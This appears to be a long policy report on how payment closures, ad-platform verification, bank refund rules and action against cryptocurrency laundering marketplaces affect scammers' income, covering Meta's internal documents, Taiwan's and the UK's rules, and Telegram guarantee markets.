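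| | Sales | Lost holdback | Commissions, goods and fees | Fixed costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A new domain every week, with an hour offline each time | 9.94 | 0 | 6.96 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| One account closed during the year | 9.62 | 0.49 | 6.73 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Every account closed after 30 days | 6.82 | 0.68 | 4.77 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

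Weekly domain seizures barely reduce profit. Closing one account removes 30% of the year's profit, a serious loss that a seller could survive. Closing every account after a month removes more than 80%, and the loss would probably grow as promoters left for a programme that could pay them reliably. The occasional complaints that pharmacies faced roughly match the single closure, while the sustained campaign against software sellers was closer to the repeated closures.

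Spare accounts can protect a seller from most of the interruption, as they did BogusBazaar. One pharmacy programme in the study by McCoy and colleagues used four banks over about six months. To cut off such a seller's income, the complainant has to find all the accounts, which takes more test purchases, and banks have to be scarce enough for the seller to run out of alternatives. It therefore mattered that three banks served most of the trade and that replacements came from the same small group.

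Somebody must also be willing to pay for a sustained campaign. A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars, far less than the seller loses, but the buyer needs a constant supply of new cards, names, addresses and phone numbers. A software company could justify the expense because it was protecting its own sales, and as the trademark owner it was entitled to complain. An ordinary scam may have many victims but nobody with as strong a reason to keep making test purchases. The booter campaign depended on university researchers, who are unlikely to report accounts indefinitely.

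Finally, cutting off a payment method works only if the seller's customers are unwilling to pay in a less convenient way. Someone shopping for cheap Viagra or a booter subscription can easily give up or go elsewhere, and most vDOS customers did so when they could no longer use PayPal. A victim of romance-baiting trusts the person asking for money and may well be willing to learn how to buy cryptocurrency. If card payments stopped working, a romance-baiting scammer would therefore probably lose less than the spam and booter studies suggest.

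## Can advertising platforms cut scams off from their victims?

Advertising platforms can block many scams when a government gives them a strong enough reason. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did so in Taiwan under the threat of heavy fines, but its software then showed the ads blocked there to people in other countries. Meta earns money from every scam ad it shows, so blocking these ads reduces its income.

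A model can now write and illustrate a convincing ad for almost nothing, but scammers still have to get people to see it. A few companies control access to most of the world's social media users, and scammers can't build a substitute. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, up from $0.26 billion in 2020, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Reported losses were higher on Facebook than on any other platform.

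### How an ad auction sells access to victims

When someone opens Facebook, Meta holds an instant auction for the advertising space. Its software favours ads that the person is likely to respond to, and the winner generally pays just enough to beat the next-best offer. Operators of fake shops, investment scams and nudify services can bid too.

The auction also helps scammers find likely victims. In Herley's model, a scammer's profit depends on how well he can pick out the few people who would pay. An ad platform does much of this sorting for him, because it has a record of what each user has clicked on. In a late 2025 Reuters series, now on the Pulitzer Prizes website, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to internal Meta documents.

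Horwitz also tested the system with ads that asked viewers whether they wanted a 10% weekly return. Three agencies agreed to work with him after he told them he didn't intend to follow Meta's rules, and each charged $30 or less to sign up. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants of his ads, with new faces and text, and suggested running them all so it could spend his money on the most effective. He declined, and his original ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. On his planned budget of about $300, that is roughly 1.5 cents per person reached and $8 per inquiry.

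Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. This gives honest advertisers a reason to check the changes but is unlikely to worry a scammer using a false name.

### What the documents revealed, and how Meta replied

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of how the company deals with fraud, and he also answered several specific points.

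| In the internal documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone gave no corrected figure |
| Automated systems ban an advertiser only if they are at least 95% certain of fraud | No specific reply. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months |
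| In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Suspected scammers below the 95% threshold pay more in the auction | The aim was to make them less competitive. Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue |
| Leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent | This is not company policy |

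Requiring 95% certainty that an advertiser is a scammer before banning it makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting one scammer continue. That ratio might suit a company that considers only the customers it loses, but it is harder to defend when victims' losses are included.

The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million for the first half of 2025. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads it considered riskiest, so the team could have removed only about 4% of them by value, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser. Meta's more ambitious overall target was to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% a year later.

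Stone's figure of a 58% drop in reports is weak evidence that scams became rarer. People report an ad when they recognise it as a scam, so more convincing ads could also reduce reports.

### What a higher price does to scammers and to Meta

Meta's staff called the higher auction prices "penalty bids". Their effect depends on how much a scammer earns per person reached. In the earlier fake shop example, one person in 500 pays $50 and the operator keeps 70%, or 7 cents per person reached. An investment scam that gets $5,000 from one person in 10,000 and keeps the same share earns 35 cents.

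In an example with invented figures, nine fake shops and one investment scam each buy a million views at 4 cents each. If a scammer drops out, a legitimate advertiser buys those views at 3 cents each. Profits are before fixed costs.

| Price for suspected scammers | Each shop's profit | Investment scam's profit | Platform's income from all the views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents (no penalty) | $30,000 | $310,000 | $400,000 |
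| 6 cents | $10,000 | $290,000 | $600,000 |
| 8 cents | Stops advertising | $270,000 | $350,000 |
| 16 cents | Stops advertising | $190,000 | $430,000 |
| 40 cents | Stops advertising | Stops advertising | $300,000 |

A penalty too small to drive anyone away only raises the platform's income. At 8 cents, the shops leave and income falls somewhat, which resembles the results Stone described. The investment scam stays because it takes so much from each victim. A price penalty therefore removes the least harmful scams first, and the platform has a financial reason to prefer a moderate penalty to one that drives every scammer away. Honest advertisers whom the software wrongly suspects pay more too.

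### A crackdown on Chinese advertisers

In 2024 Meta briefly enforced its rules much more strictly on ads from China, where the government blocks Facebook but lets companies advertise on it to people abroad. Chinese advertisers brought Meta more than $18 billion that year. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

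Reuters reported that Meta then asked the team to pause its work, after what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg). Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary. He also said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

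Halving the share of revenue that comes from banned ads would cost Meta roughly $1.8 billion a year if no legitimate advertisers took over the space. The crackdown showed that Meta could do this within months, using its own staff and tools. It is unclear whether the reduction would have lasted, because Meta stopped before advertisers had much time to adapt.

Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller ones, so it often doesn't know who the advertiser is. It also protects the large agencies' ads: if its software flags one, the ad usually stays up until a person has reviewed it, which may take days. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, and more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. They proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million and expected the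 advertisers to move to others.

### Taiwan's rules and their results

Taiwan offers something close to a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what happened there after its rules changed with what happened elsewhere. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify people who advertise financial products, which means checking their identity before accepting their ads. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators. A broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a law firm's summary. The new rules required large platforms to verify all their advertisers.

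Meta staff wrote that Taiwan's regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. About 18% of Meta's ad revenue in Taiwan, or $342 million a year, came from ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products, so its total ad revenue there was about $1.9 billion a year. Fines for about 10,600 unverified scam ads would have exceeded that total. The staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would cost less than disobeying, and Meta rushed to comply.

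Actual fines have been much smaller. In July 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) reported a fine of NT$15 million (about $500,000) after Taiwanese authorities found 23 cases in which Facebook had not properly disclosed who was behind an ad. Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 that year. Meta's response seems to have depended on the threat of per-ad fines, which would have grown with the number of scams it showed.

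Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that over about a year, stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating someone by 94%. Several differences could explain the gap:

- **What they counted:** Meta's figure covers scam ads in general, and the ministry's covers two types that the government was targeting. If those two types made up 30% of all scam ads and nothing else changed, a 96% fall in them would reduce the total by 29%.
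- **What had changed:** Meta tested the effect of verification. The ministry was describing a package that also included an AI system for scanning ads, a website where citizens could report them, and fines.
- **When they measured:** Meta looked at the immediate effect, before the government had been enforcing the rules for long.

The ministry wanted its law to look successful, and Meta had reason to play down the value of a measure it disliked, although Meta's staff prepared the figures for internal use.

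Verification alone was unlikely to remove nearly all scam ads. One internal analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares totals rather than rates, verified advertisers produced a third of the problematic advertising.

Victims' losses have fallen too. In January 2026, the technology news site mashdigi reported that losses from fake investments had fallen 70%. Police figures in King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) show 43% fewer cases of telecom and online fraud as a whole, and 71% lower losses, in July 2026 than in August 2024. Ad rules can't explain the whole decline. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that the number of suspicious bank accounts fell from a peak of 150,000 in 2024 to under 1,000 by mid-2025, after Taiwan introduced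 new tools to detect them.

### Where the blocked ads went

Scammers who lost a bank or a website had to look for another, but an advertiser blocked in Taiwan might not have to do anything. Meta lets advertisers target several countries at once, and its software decides how to divide the spending among them. When Taiwan's rules blocked an ad, the software showed it more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta's staff wrote that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move as well.

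The scammer reaches about as many people as before, and Meta recovers much of the revenue it would have lost. The conversion rate may fall if the ad was written for Taiwanese readers, but a model can now translate and adapt it at almost no cost. Meta's staff concluded that they would only move scams from one market to another unless the company verified advertisers everywhere.

Comparing Taiwan with its neighbours would also overstate the rules' benefit, because some of the neighbours' extra scam ads would be ones blocked in Taiwan. Meta's documents don't give the share of blocked ads that moved to other countries, so the rules' net effect worldwide is unknown.

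Country-by-country rules remain common. In 2025, for instance, Meta introduced verification for investment ads aimed at users in India (Meta, 2025). When Horwitz tested Meta's system, it required verification before he could advertise in Taiwan or Singapore but let the ads run without it in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Scams have also changed form within Taiwan. According to King of Computer Media, cases involving social media posts and single-page shopping sites rose by 56% and losses by 733%, so the average loss per case rose more than fivefold. Many of these scammers attract people with ordinary posts offering cheap farm produce or fan merchandise, which advertiser verification doesn't cover. Globally, Meta estimated in 2024 that its users saw 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ads, compared with 15 billion high-risk scam ads.

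Removal counts are a poor measure of how well platforms cut scams off from their victims. Meta removed about 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, including more than 3.1 million in 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Monthly removals were therefore about a third higher in 2026 than before, perhaps because scammers submitted more ads or because Meta got better at catching them. Over the same months of 2026, Meta closed just over 40,000 advertising accounts, about one for every 80 ads removed. Closing accounts should hurt scammers more than removing ads, because accounts are much harder to replace.

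### What universal verification would cost, and what it can't do

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to turn away advertisers who failed. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so Meta's estimate probably includes other costs. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

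Reuters reported that Meta had chosen to verify everyone only where the law required it. The company's estimates help to explain why.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Setting up universal verification | About $2 billion |
| Revenue at risk from turning advertisers away (4.8% of 2024 revenue) | Up to $7.9 billion a year |
| Income from the riskiest scam ads | $7 billion a year |
| Fines Meta expected for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
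| Cost if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

Verifying every advertiser is a bad investment for Meta if it only avoids $1 billion in fines. It could be worth the cost if Meta were liable for victims' losses, depending on how much fraud it prevented. Most of the possible cost is lost revenue, though, and some of that revenue would have come from scams.

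Verification also has practical limits. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that scammers used AI tools to make fake identity documents and could easily buy other people's accounts. Criminals can also hijack a real person's account, as happened to a Canadian air force recruiter whose friends then lost money in a cryptocurrency scam. Some scammers run real companies. Meta found a marketing firm in Tainan, Taiwan, publishing large numbers of ads that impersonated investment experts. An identity check wouldn't reveal that such a firm was dishonest, but it can help police find the people responsible if they live where police can reach them.

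Verifying advertisers' identities helps mainly by making a ban harder to escape. A banned scammer who could otherwise sign up again with another email address needs a new identity, and romance-baiting crews have paid $70 to $100 for one. If an account reaches 100,000 people before Meta bans it, a $100 identity adds only 0.1 cents to the cost of reaching each person. If Meta catches it after 1,000 people, the identity adds 10 cents, which is more than a fake shop earns from each person, though an investment scam that earns 35 cents could still continue. Verification therefore works best when the platform detects scams quickly, and it works only if the platform also stops the same people from returning under other names.

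Google's experience suggests that verifying advertisers makes scams harder to advertise. By 2025 Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and an internal Meta review found that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Verification did not keep out all abusers, though. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Google suspended more than 24.9 million accounts for breaking its rules in 2025.

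### New commitments, laws and lawsuits

Meta promised in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (March 2026) that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk firms such as local ice cream shops. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, nearly all from ads, so 10% is about $20 billion. That is more than the $16 billion Meta once projected it would earn from ads for scams and banned goods. The plan will do much less to reduce scams if Meta misjudges which advertisers are low-risk.

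In the European Union, outside organisations can get scams removed under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to prioritise reports from approved "trusted flaggers". One of these, the Lithuanian group Debunk.org, got 26,255 Facebook pages taken down in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). The group estimated that the pages had run about 5.9 million ads. It did not measure how many of the operators came back.

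The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam ads, including AI-made ones in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta had expected $1 billion in fines, though the Commission may impose a much smaller fine than the maximum or drop the case. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

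Other governments have chosen different rules:

- **Singapore** already requires verification. It told Reuters that it would extend its rules, including by requiring facial recognition to catch ads that impersonate public figures.
- **Britain's** Online Safety Act of 2023 contains a duty for the largest services to keep fraudulent ads away from users, with details left to the regulator, Ofcom. Banks there must refund many victims of authorised push payment fraud, but the platforms where the scams started don't have to share that cost.
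- **Australia** passed a Scams Prevention Framework in 2025. It allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for those that fail to take reasonable steps.

Campaigners in the United States want states to pass a model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act. Their central demand is that platforms verify advertisers before showing their ads (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). They argue that without a common standard, scammers move from one platform to another.

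American courts may also change what scams cost Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued the company in December 2025 for allegedly profiting from scams, which Meta denies. In September 2026 three users sued it over ads for cryptocurrency scams (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). American law generally protects platforms from liability for what others post, but it is less clear how far this covers ads that a platform's own AI helped write.

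As rules increase, regulators also need better ways to measure scam advertising. Japanese regulators judged Meta partly by searching its public Ad Library, a database of the ads on its platforms. Reuters reported that Meta's staff repeated the searches regulators were likely to make and deleted the scams they found, which made the results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms too. A regulator could get a fairer picture from a random sample of the ads that people in its country had seen.

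### Text messages and phone calls

Phone companies can make text messages and phone calls harder for scammers to use, even though these don't pass through an ad auction. Singapore makes organisations register any name they want to display as the sender of a text, and phones label messages from unregistered names as likely scams. This makes it more difficult to pose as a bank, but it doesn't stop messages from ordinary numbers or those sent through internet services such as iMessage and WhatsApp, which the phone company doesn't carry as texts.

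Phone companies can also block calls that arrive from abroad but display a domestic number. Scammers then have to rent local numbers and replace the ones people report. If a model holds the conversation, numbers become a larger share of the cost of each call, but they are cheap, and many companies sell them.

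## Can banks, payment firms and crypto services stop the money from fraud?

Banks can reduce fraud when they have to pay for part of it. After the UK made banks refund most victims of scam transfers, the value of those scams fell by about a fifth, although some scammers moved to foreign accounts and cryptocurrency. Action against fake merchants and criminal marketplaces has mostly forced scammers to change suppliers.

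A victim's money usually takes one of three routes, and the chance of getting it back differs a lot between them.

| Route | How the scammer collects | Who can stop the payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Through the merchant account of a fake or borrowed business | The victim's bank, the acquiring bank or a payment processor | The victim's bank, for months, through a chargeback |
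| Bank transfer | Through a money mule's account | The victim's bank or the mule's bank | The mule's bank, until the mule passes the money on |
| Cryptocurrency | Into a wallet that the scammer controls | The victim's bank or the exchange that sells the coins | Almost nobody, unless the company that issues the coins can freeze them |

The complaints that shut down sellers of pirated software would not work as well against scams, because they depended on ordering a product from a seller that stayed in business for months. A romance-baiting scammer has no product to order, and a fake shop may be gone before a complaint arrives. The victim also approves the payment, so it looks normal to a bank checking for stolen cards. Visa acknowledges this limit in a report summarised in Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026). Nearly $1 billion in scam activity came to light in the second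 half of 2025, according to the same report.

### Front companies and the processors that serve them

Fake shops still need merchant accounts, and many shops can share a few. In *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* (2025), the security company Recorded Future linked a shop that imitated the German supermarket Lidl to 70 others through 12 merchant accounts. The busiest account took payments for 25 of the sites over about two months. The sites were 65 days old on average, so a complaint about a single site would often have come too late. Closing all 12 accounts would have interrupted the whole network until its operators could open new ones.

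Several of these accounts probably belonged to front companies. In transaction laundering, a seller passes its card payments through the account of a different business, so the acquiring bank doesn't know what it is processing. One account belonged to an apparent pet shop but took payments for three unrelated scam sites, including one that used the name of the fashion brand DKNY. A bank that inspected the pet shop might have found nothing wrong. A generative model can give such a company a convincing website for almost nothing, but the operator still needs a company and a bank that will accept it.

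Some payment processors allegedly know they are handling money from fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought more than 40 cases against payment processors since 2001. In September 2026 it settled one with Nuvei, a Canadian processor. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) alleges that Nuvei processed over $30 million for Reimage, a tech support scam, although Nuvei's own staff had called the business "very bad". It also alleges that Nuvei helped Reimage avoid the card networks' fraud monitoring. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to consumers and accepted a ban on serving tech support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up ads.

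The $4.85 million payment may not be enough to deter other processors. A high-risk seller can pay 10% of its sales in fees, which would be $3 million on sales of $30 million. A processor that cared only about money would then accept such a seller if it thought the chance of having to make that payment was below 62%. At an ordinary fee of 2%, the threshold would be 12%. The calculation leaves out legal costs and the ban, which add to the deterrent, but also the fees from other sellers covered by the settlement, which reduce it.

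The FTC holds a processor responsible only if it knew about the fraud, should have known or deliberately avoided finding out. Ferguson and Meador argue that stricter liability would make processors turn away new and unproven businesses, most of them honest. But their approach gives processors little legal reason to look closely at a front company that shows no obvious warning signs. Processors do have a financial reason, because the acquiring side has to cover chargebacks if the seller disappears.

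None of this shows that scammers now earn less through cards. Reimage also used another processor, Paddle, which paid $5 million in 2025 over its work for tech support schemes. The FTC was already sending refunds to Reimage's victims in March 2025, so the Nuvei case came too late to cut off that scam's income. Its effect depends on whether other processors become more careful, probably by charging suspicious sellers higher fees or making them wait longer.

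### How the UK made banks share the loss

In authorised push payment fraud, the victim sends the money by ordinary bank transfer. It reaches a mule's account within seconds, and whoever controls the account sends it on. It often goes to a second mule before leaving the country or being converted into cryptocurrency. By the time the victim calls the bank, the first account may be empty.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most of the money that scammers trick individuals, very small businesses and charities into sending. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct £100. It can then recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was very careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover transfers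 abroad or most payments into a victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange.

Before the rule, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but the mule's bank generally paid nothing. That bank now loses up to £5,000 in this example, so it has a reason to look for mules among its customers.

Refunding the victim doesn't take anything from the scammer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The UK's reimbursement rule therefore reduces scammers' income mainly by giving banks a reason to stop payments before the money is sent.

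Most of the 23 payment firms in the evaluation improved their monitoring. Many also added warnings, or had specialist staff phone customers to talk them out of suspicious payments. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code introduced new machine-learning models and held risky payments for checking. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Fewer firms tried to stop the money once it had reached a money mule, and attempts to make firms share data in real time had stalled.

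Two other controls work alongside the refund rule:

- **Delays:** since October 2024, a separate law has let UK banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have good reason to suspect fraud. A pause gives the victim time to talk to somebody other than the scammer.
- **Payee-name checks:** the bank compares the name a customer types in with the name on the receiving account. A scammer can get around the check by explaining why the account belongs to somebody else. When the victim pays into their own account at a crypto exchange, the names match.

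Better mule detection can cut a gang's income by reducing how much each account receives before the bank closes it. In an invented example, a gang pays £1,000 for a mule account. If the account receives £20,000 before the bank closes it, it costs the gang 5% of the takings. If it receives only £4,000, it costs 25%. Frontier Economics did not measure what mules or launderers charge, so its results don't show whether laundering became more expensive.

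### Did the rule reduce fraud?

In the year after the rule, scams sent through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant bank transfers, were worth £73 million less than in 2023, a fall of about 21%. Frontier Economics counted each scam by the date of the payment and included only those reported within six months, or within three months for the number of payments in the table below.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
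|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent by Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses through international transfers | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Losses through payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |
| All losses to this type of fraud, by the date banks closed the claim | £460 million (2023) | £576 million (2025) |

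The rule probably caused part of the fall. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain a change this large. Firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had driven much of their investment. Some of the improvement may be due to name checks and the law on delays, which Frontier Economics noted were outside the scope of the evaluation.

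Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Losses through international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose by £39 million. If the rule caused that whole increase, it cancelled out about half of the £73 million fall. Losses through crypto exchanges rose by £94 million, but they had been growing since the spring of 2023, before the regulator finalised the rules. Most banks' figures already include payments to exchanges, so the 21% is roughly what remained after that increase.

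The last row of the table, which seems to contradict the 21% fall, counts scams differently. It comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many claims from 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. UK Finance also includes international transfers and larger companies.

That explanation is less convincing for 2026. Losses in the first half of the year were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Cases rose by 25%, and 69% of them were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly when the goods fail to arrive. Much of the increase must therefore be recent fraud.

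The rise appears to have happened during 2025. UK Finance (2026) reported 248,070 cases that year. Together with the percentage increases for 2026, this implies about 111,000 cases and £259 million of losses in the first half of 2025, and about 137,000 cases and £317 million in the second. The second-half figures almost match those for early 2026. If these estimates are right, reported fraud rose again around the end of the rule's first year and then levelled off. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments increased in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in scams that took smaller sums.

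The evidence supports a real fall in scammers' income from transfers within the UK during the first year, partly offset by a change of channel, but it doesn't show that the fall lasted. Frontier Economics argues that scams would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, so the true benefit could be larger than £73 million, but it could not estimate by how much.

### Careless customers and honest ones

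Critics of the refund rule worried that customers would take less care if someone else bore the loss (moral hazard), but the evaluation found no sign of this. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam.

These percentages are a weak test of moral hazard because they measure how often a bank could prove carelessness or lying, and banks told the evaluators that the carelessness exception was hard to use. One firm still rejected more than a quarter of its claims on those grounds, while others never did. Better evidence against moral hazard is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, since people can't rely on a refund they haven't heard of. The risk could grow as more people learn about the rule, and scammers could mention the refund to reassure hesitant victims.

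False refund claims are a possible new source of income for fraudsters. Two accomplices could send money between their accounts, report the payment as a scam and keep the refund. Generative models could easily produce chat messages and invoices to support the story. Confirmed cases are rare, but a few firms suspect that such claims have increased.

Fraud controls subject honest customers to delays and questions because scams are such a small share of all payments. At £116 per £1 million, a bank whose customers send £1 billion will pass on about £116,000 to scammers. If its software stops half of that and mistakenly stops 0.1% of honest payments, it holds up about £17 of honest money for every £1 of fraud it catches. The bank can call the customers, but the delay may still upset someone waiting to complete a house purchase.

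Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on cryptocurrency, international payments, suspected mules and customers who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments continued to grow. Some firms may respond by refusing customers who look risky, and an honest person mistaken for a mule could lose their account.

The rule also costs banks £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report and subtracting the whole £39 million increase in international fraud gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. That range leaves out victims' distress and assumes that fraud would not have grown without the rule.

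Refunds are also uneven. In the 18 months to March 2026, consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 fell within the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks refunded 88% of the money in those covered claims. The regulator planned to start consulting on changes in December 2026.

### Who pays in other countries

Other governments make banks pay in fewer situations.

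| Place | When a bank owes the victim money |
|---|---|
| UK | In most cases, even if the bank did nothing wrong |
| European Union | Under rules agreed in November 2025, when the scammer posed as the victim's bank, or when the bank lacked adequate fraud controls |
| Australia | When the bank failed to meet its duties under the Scams Prevention Framework |
| Singapore | When the bank failed to meet set duties and a phishing scammer took money without the customer's approval |

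The agreed EU rules also let banks recover money from an online platform that left a scam up after someone had reported it. In Singapore, a phone company pays if the bank met its duties but the phone company did not. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The rule does not cover romance-baiting and other scams in which the victim approves the payment. Since July 2025, however, the police have been able to order a bank to block transfers by someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed.

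A bank that pays only when it breaks a rule has little reason to do more than follow the rule. Under the UK system, a bank gains from any measure that prevents more losses than it costs, including measures against scams that lawmakers had not thought of. But a bank also pays for frauds it could not have stopped, while other companies that helped cause them pay nothing. In the first half of 2026, 58% of UK cases started on online platforms.

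Bank transfer fraud is also a large problem in the EU. The Payments Association (2026), an industry body, cites official European figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent transfers and €2.2 billion in losses. The small difference suggests that European banks, like British ones, rarely recover the money.

### Marketplaces that launder cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency lets a scammer collect money without a merchant account or a mule's bank account. The victim buys coins on an exchange and sends them to a wallet the scammer controls. No bank can reverse that transfer. The scammer then needs someone to turn the coins into money a bank will accept.

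Many scammers find launderers on guarantee marketplaces. These are networks of Chinese-language chat groups, mostly on Telegram, where sellers also offer stolen data, fake identity documents and deepfake tools. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Guarantee* (2026) describes one where sellers pay a deposit, from a few thousand dollars for hacking services to tens of thousands for laundering. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Criminals pay for this protection because they can't take a dishonest launderer to court.

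Criminals can easily replace a launderer while such a market exists, but the market itself should be harder to replace because thousands of criminals have to trust whoever holds their money. A few large markets have handled most of the known trade, and all of them have relied on Telegram and on USDT, a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value at one dollar). Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze the tokens in any wallet.

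| Marketplace | Action against it | What happened to its trade |
|---|---|---|
| Huione, later called Haowang | US money-laundering finding and Telegram ban, May 2025 | Fell by nearly 100% |
| Tudou | Pressure from Chinese police | Fell by about 74%, closed in early 2026 |
| Xinbi | Telegram ban, May 2025 | Daily inflows nearly doubled by December 2025 |
| Xinbi | UK sanctions, March 2026 | About $35 million a day in 2026 |
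| Xinbi | US sanctions, seizure of its Telegram channels and $52.8 million, September 2026 | Announced a move to another stablecoin |

Huione had handled at least $31 billion since 2021, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic. When Huione closed, it sent its sellers to Tudou, in which it owned a large stake. According to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, payments through Huione's sister company, Huione Pay, rose by 50% after the Telegram ban, probably because Tudou's sellers used it. Xinbi opened new Telegram channels, and Telegram did not ban it again. Telegram told researchers that such markets gave Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad.

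Chinese-language Telegram markets were handling about $2 billion a month while Tudou was still open, according to Elliptic figures in ForkLog's *Chinese Darknet Transactions on Telegram Surge to $2 Billion*. Huione averaged well under $1 billion a month over its lifetime, although it probably handled more towards the end. Closing Huione therefore seems to have moved the business without shrinking it.

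Tudou's closure may have had more effect. Robinson puts Xinbi's trade after the closure at $35 million a day, or about $1 billion a month. If the two Elliptic figures are comparable, Xinbi was handling about half of the markets' earlier combined trade. The rest may have moved to the dozens of smaller marketplaces or to private deals, or it may have disappeared.

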